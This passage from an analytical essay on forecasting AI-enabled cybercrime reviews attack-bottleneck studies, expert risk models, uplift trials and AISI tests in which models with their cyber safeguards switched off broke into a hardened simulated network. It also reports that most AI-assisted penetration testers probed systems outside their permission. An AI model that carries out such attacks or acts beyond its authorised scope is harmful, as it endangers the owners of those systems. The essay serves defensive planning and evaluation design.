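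To find out which phases took the most resources, ten Google security experts assessed 13 well-known attacks, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the 2013 theft of customer data from the retailer Target. For each phase, they estimated the working days and money that a typical Google expert would need to repeat it without AI. Any phase that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck. Preparing the malicious software was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%.

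By these figures, even if malicious software were free, the average attack would still cost about 64% of what it did before. This estimate may understate the effect on offenders who could not have produced the software however much they spent.

A costly phase is also not always the one that limits how often a crime can happen. Recruiting someone to receive stolen money may be cheap but still delay the whole operation. The framework's last phase covers actions such as stealing or encrypting data, so it ends before the offender turns the data into money. This endpoint suits espionage and sabotage, which account for several of the 13 cases, but it leaves out the step that most often limited the profitable crimes in the historical record.

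Rodriguez and colleagues then ran 50 challenges on an early-2025 version of Google's Gemini, which solved 11. That total is now out of date, but the breakdown is still useful. The model solved 40% of the challenges that tested avoiding detection and only 6% of those that involved exploiting software flaws. Most evaluations at the time concentrated on exploiting flaws, so they would have missed the area where this model was strongest.

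### Estimating the whole chain

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tries to estimate the harm itself. It models nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a top state agency. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before. A computer repeatedly draws values for every quantity from the experts' ranges, which produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

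Getting the estimates was slow. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed them with the others and revised them. The estimates describe how the risk would change as attackers' AI became able to solve harder tasks from two public hacking benchmarks. For the remaining scenarios, the team used an AI model to simulate five experts.

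Expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. This result depends heavily on the imaginary experts. The team could compare them with real experts in the ransomware scenario, where the two groups gave similar probabilities. But the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the real experts' estimates, and the real experts expected a much larger increase in total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

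The real experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. It may also be because security experts have seen plenty of attacks succeed and fail, but have much less basis for guessing how many people will take up a new tool. The forecaster could use records of past adoption to estimate a range for the number of attackers using AI in each year, and the security experts could concentrate on the chance of success. The range would still be wide, but anyone could check where it came from.

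### Designing a more useful test

In an uplift study, the control group should have the tools offenders already use, because a comparison with no tools exaggerates what AI adds. Researchers can't easily buy criminal services such as phishing kits, but they can provide free hacking software and a budget for lawful equivalents. As downloadable AI models improve, the control group should get those too, so that the study measures what a new model adds to the best one an offender could already run at home.

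*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairly realistic comparison. The study recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission, and matched them by experience in 20 pairs. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI coding agent that ran on a downloadable model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network from a computer set up with Kali, a standard collection of hacking tools.

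| | With AI | Without AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of security problems found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Share who found a problem inside the internal network | 65% | 15% | Never got in |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |

A test of the agent alone would have suggested that it could not get past the outer part of the network, but most of the experienced people who directed it got past it. This is a strong reason to test skilled users as well as novices, especially as forum discussions suggested that experienced programmers had gained the most from AI. However, the best individual score came from someone without AI, so the most capable attackers may gain less than the average suggests.

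The study doesn't show how these attacks would have fared against an alert defender, because it didn't measure detection. Detection could matter a lot, since 15 of the 20 people with AI tested systems they had no permission to touch, compared with two of the 20 without it. A criminal wouldn't have permission to test any of the systems, but so much stray activity might reveal the attack.

A larger trial of less skilled people had a very different result. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which RAND ran for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial found no statistically significant uplift from AI, and participants almost never completed the harder challenges even with it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so skill may not be the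 only reason their results differed.

RAND's result was soon out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 had made these abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Unlike the original trial, the new study compared AI agents with humans, so some of the change may come from letting the AI do the work instead of advising a novice, but offenders can also let the AI do the work.

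Other results have become outdated just as quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but two newer OpenAI models, with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, broke in without human help in every run they completed. In biology, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations from the 2025 laboratory trial. The models had frequently given wrong advice on points that 2026 models were more likely to get right. So wrong advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held the novices back, and a repeat of the trial with newer models might turn out differently.

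Evaluators should repeat their tests when the tools used with a model improve, as well as when a new model comes out. Testing a model in June 2026 with only a chat window would have given little warning of what attackers could do with the same model once they had Artex.

Tests should also cover the parts of a crime that involve no hacking. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security practitioner Sanabria (2026) discusses a new benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model can find software flaws. Sanabria thinks opportunistic attackers don't need new flaws because years-old ones still work well enough. Sanabria wrote this in September, before a wave of newly disclosed flaws in October, but it fits what the NCSC found about the autumn attacks. For many ordinary crimes, a high score at finding new flaws is like model A's 70-point gain.

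For fraud, a better test might use a simulated bank. Participants would try to move play money out of it while real fraud investigators tried to stop them. The evaluators would record how much got through with and without AI. They could test persuasion on volunteers who had agreed to receive fake sales calls sometime in the following month. These tests would be harder to run than a coding puzzle. The evaluators would also have to keep some results private, since publishing a list of laundering methods that work would help offenders.

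### How long defenders have to prepare

Adoption lags are also useful to defenders, because they can prepare during the lag. The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones. During this gap, defenders know what offenders will soon be able to do and have a chance to get ready. A misuse evaluation can start the buffer by revealing a new ability early. The adoption lag then adds more time, because offenders don't all use an ability as soon as they can get it:

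preparation time = time until offenders can get the ability + adoption lag

Downloadable models shorten the first part. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites AISI's finding that the best of them now match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's tests from January to September 2025. Lee and Barry (2026) found a similar gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

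Offenders began using AI agents repeatedly for break-ins about ten months after capable coding agents arrived. Adding four to seven months gives defenders 14 to 17 months from the release of a closed model. If offenders move as fast as they did with Artex, which took at most four months, defenders have 11 months or less. If the closed model's guardrails don't work, defenders lose the added four to seven months. By comparison, American phone companies needed most of the 1990s to get rid of cloning.

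These sums are optimistic in one respect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the gap between release dates isn't the same as the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, since attackers may get the ability another way, such as through stolen access. The gap also doesn't show when defenders will have defenses in place. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that defenders often adopt AI more slowly than attackers can exploit it, so they may waste much of the time they have. Defenders have even less time to deal with individual software flaws. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Lee showed that a downloadable model could use published security fixes to work out how to attack a web browser before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 a time.

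Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability for a limited period, or by forecasting the ability sooner. Trying to keep it from offenders permanently would probably fail, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly once someone has built the first. For example, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls on a fixed level of ability would therefore have to cover more and more people, eventually including private individuals.

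Bernardi and colleagues recommend that society also adapt, which means reducing the harm from an ability that people already have. They divide the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. In the earlier bank theft example, a bank could make it harder to open accounts for receiving stolen money (avoidance), hold large payments to new recipients for a day (defence), and freeze and return money after a theft (remedy). The first two would help against both imaginary models, because they don't depend on how the offender built the website.

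A bank can compare the time it needs to prepare with the time it is likely to have. If new payment controls take two years to introduce and the forecast gives the bank 14 months after a test confirms the ability, it has to start ten months before that test. It therefore has to act on a trend in test scores and accept that some of the preparation will turn out to be unnecessary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, society's efforts to build resilience to AI are so far "uneven and largely untested". Toner concedes that if AI advances very fast, even a well-used buffer may be too short.

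### The rare, determined attacker

Some people who worry about AI misuse would object that averages over ordinary offenders don't address their concern, which is a single attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone attempts such an attack once every ten years, and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. If a successful attack would cause £50 billion of harm, the expected added harm is 0.1 × 0.02 × £50 billion, or £100 million a year, more than 100 times the total for model B. Fraud statistics and forum posts would not reveal this attacker in advance.

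The bottlenecks that slowed ordinary offenders might not apply either. An attacker who doesn't want money doesn't need to launder it, and may need only one successful jailbreak. Joseph Popp, who mailed out his ransomware disks almost 24 years before CryptoLocker, is a small-scale example. An accurate forecast of when extortionists would adopt ransomware on a large scale could still have missed him.

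This objection is largely right, and it applies to uplift studies too. If AI would enable one person in 1,000 to carry out an attack, a trial that gave AI to 77 people would have a 93% chance of including no such person. The absence of past attacks isn't very reassuring either. An event with a yearly chance of nearly 6% would still have about a one in 20 chance of not happening in 50 years, and the past 50 years were mostly without AI.

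But a rare, determined attacker still has to complete every step, and Popp's plan was weak at almost all of them. In DeepMind's exercise, even some of the most damaging cyberattacks on record had a few especially demanding phases. Evaluators can test whether AI makes those phases much easier. To do this, they should recruit the most capable people they can find, give them months instead of hours, turn off the AI's safeguards, and report the best result alongside the average.

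The objection is also no reason to ignore adoption records for fraud or ordinary extortion, where the losses come from thousands of offenders. A bank can reasonably plan around the middle of a forecast and adjust as evidence comes in. But a government worried about a catastrophic attack should assume an adoption lag of zero, because a single early adopter could carry one out. Its preparation time is then only the time until the attacker can get the ability. For cyberattacks with a downloadable model, that is currently about four to seven months after a comparable closed model comes out.
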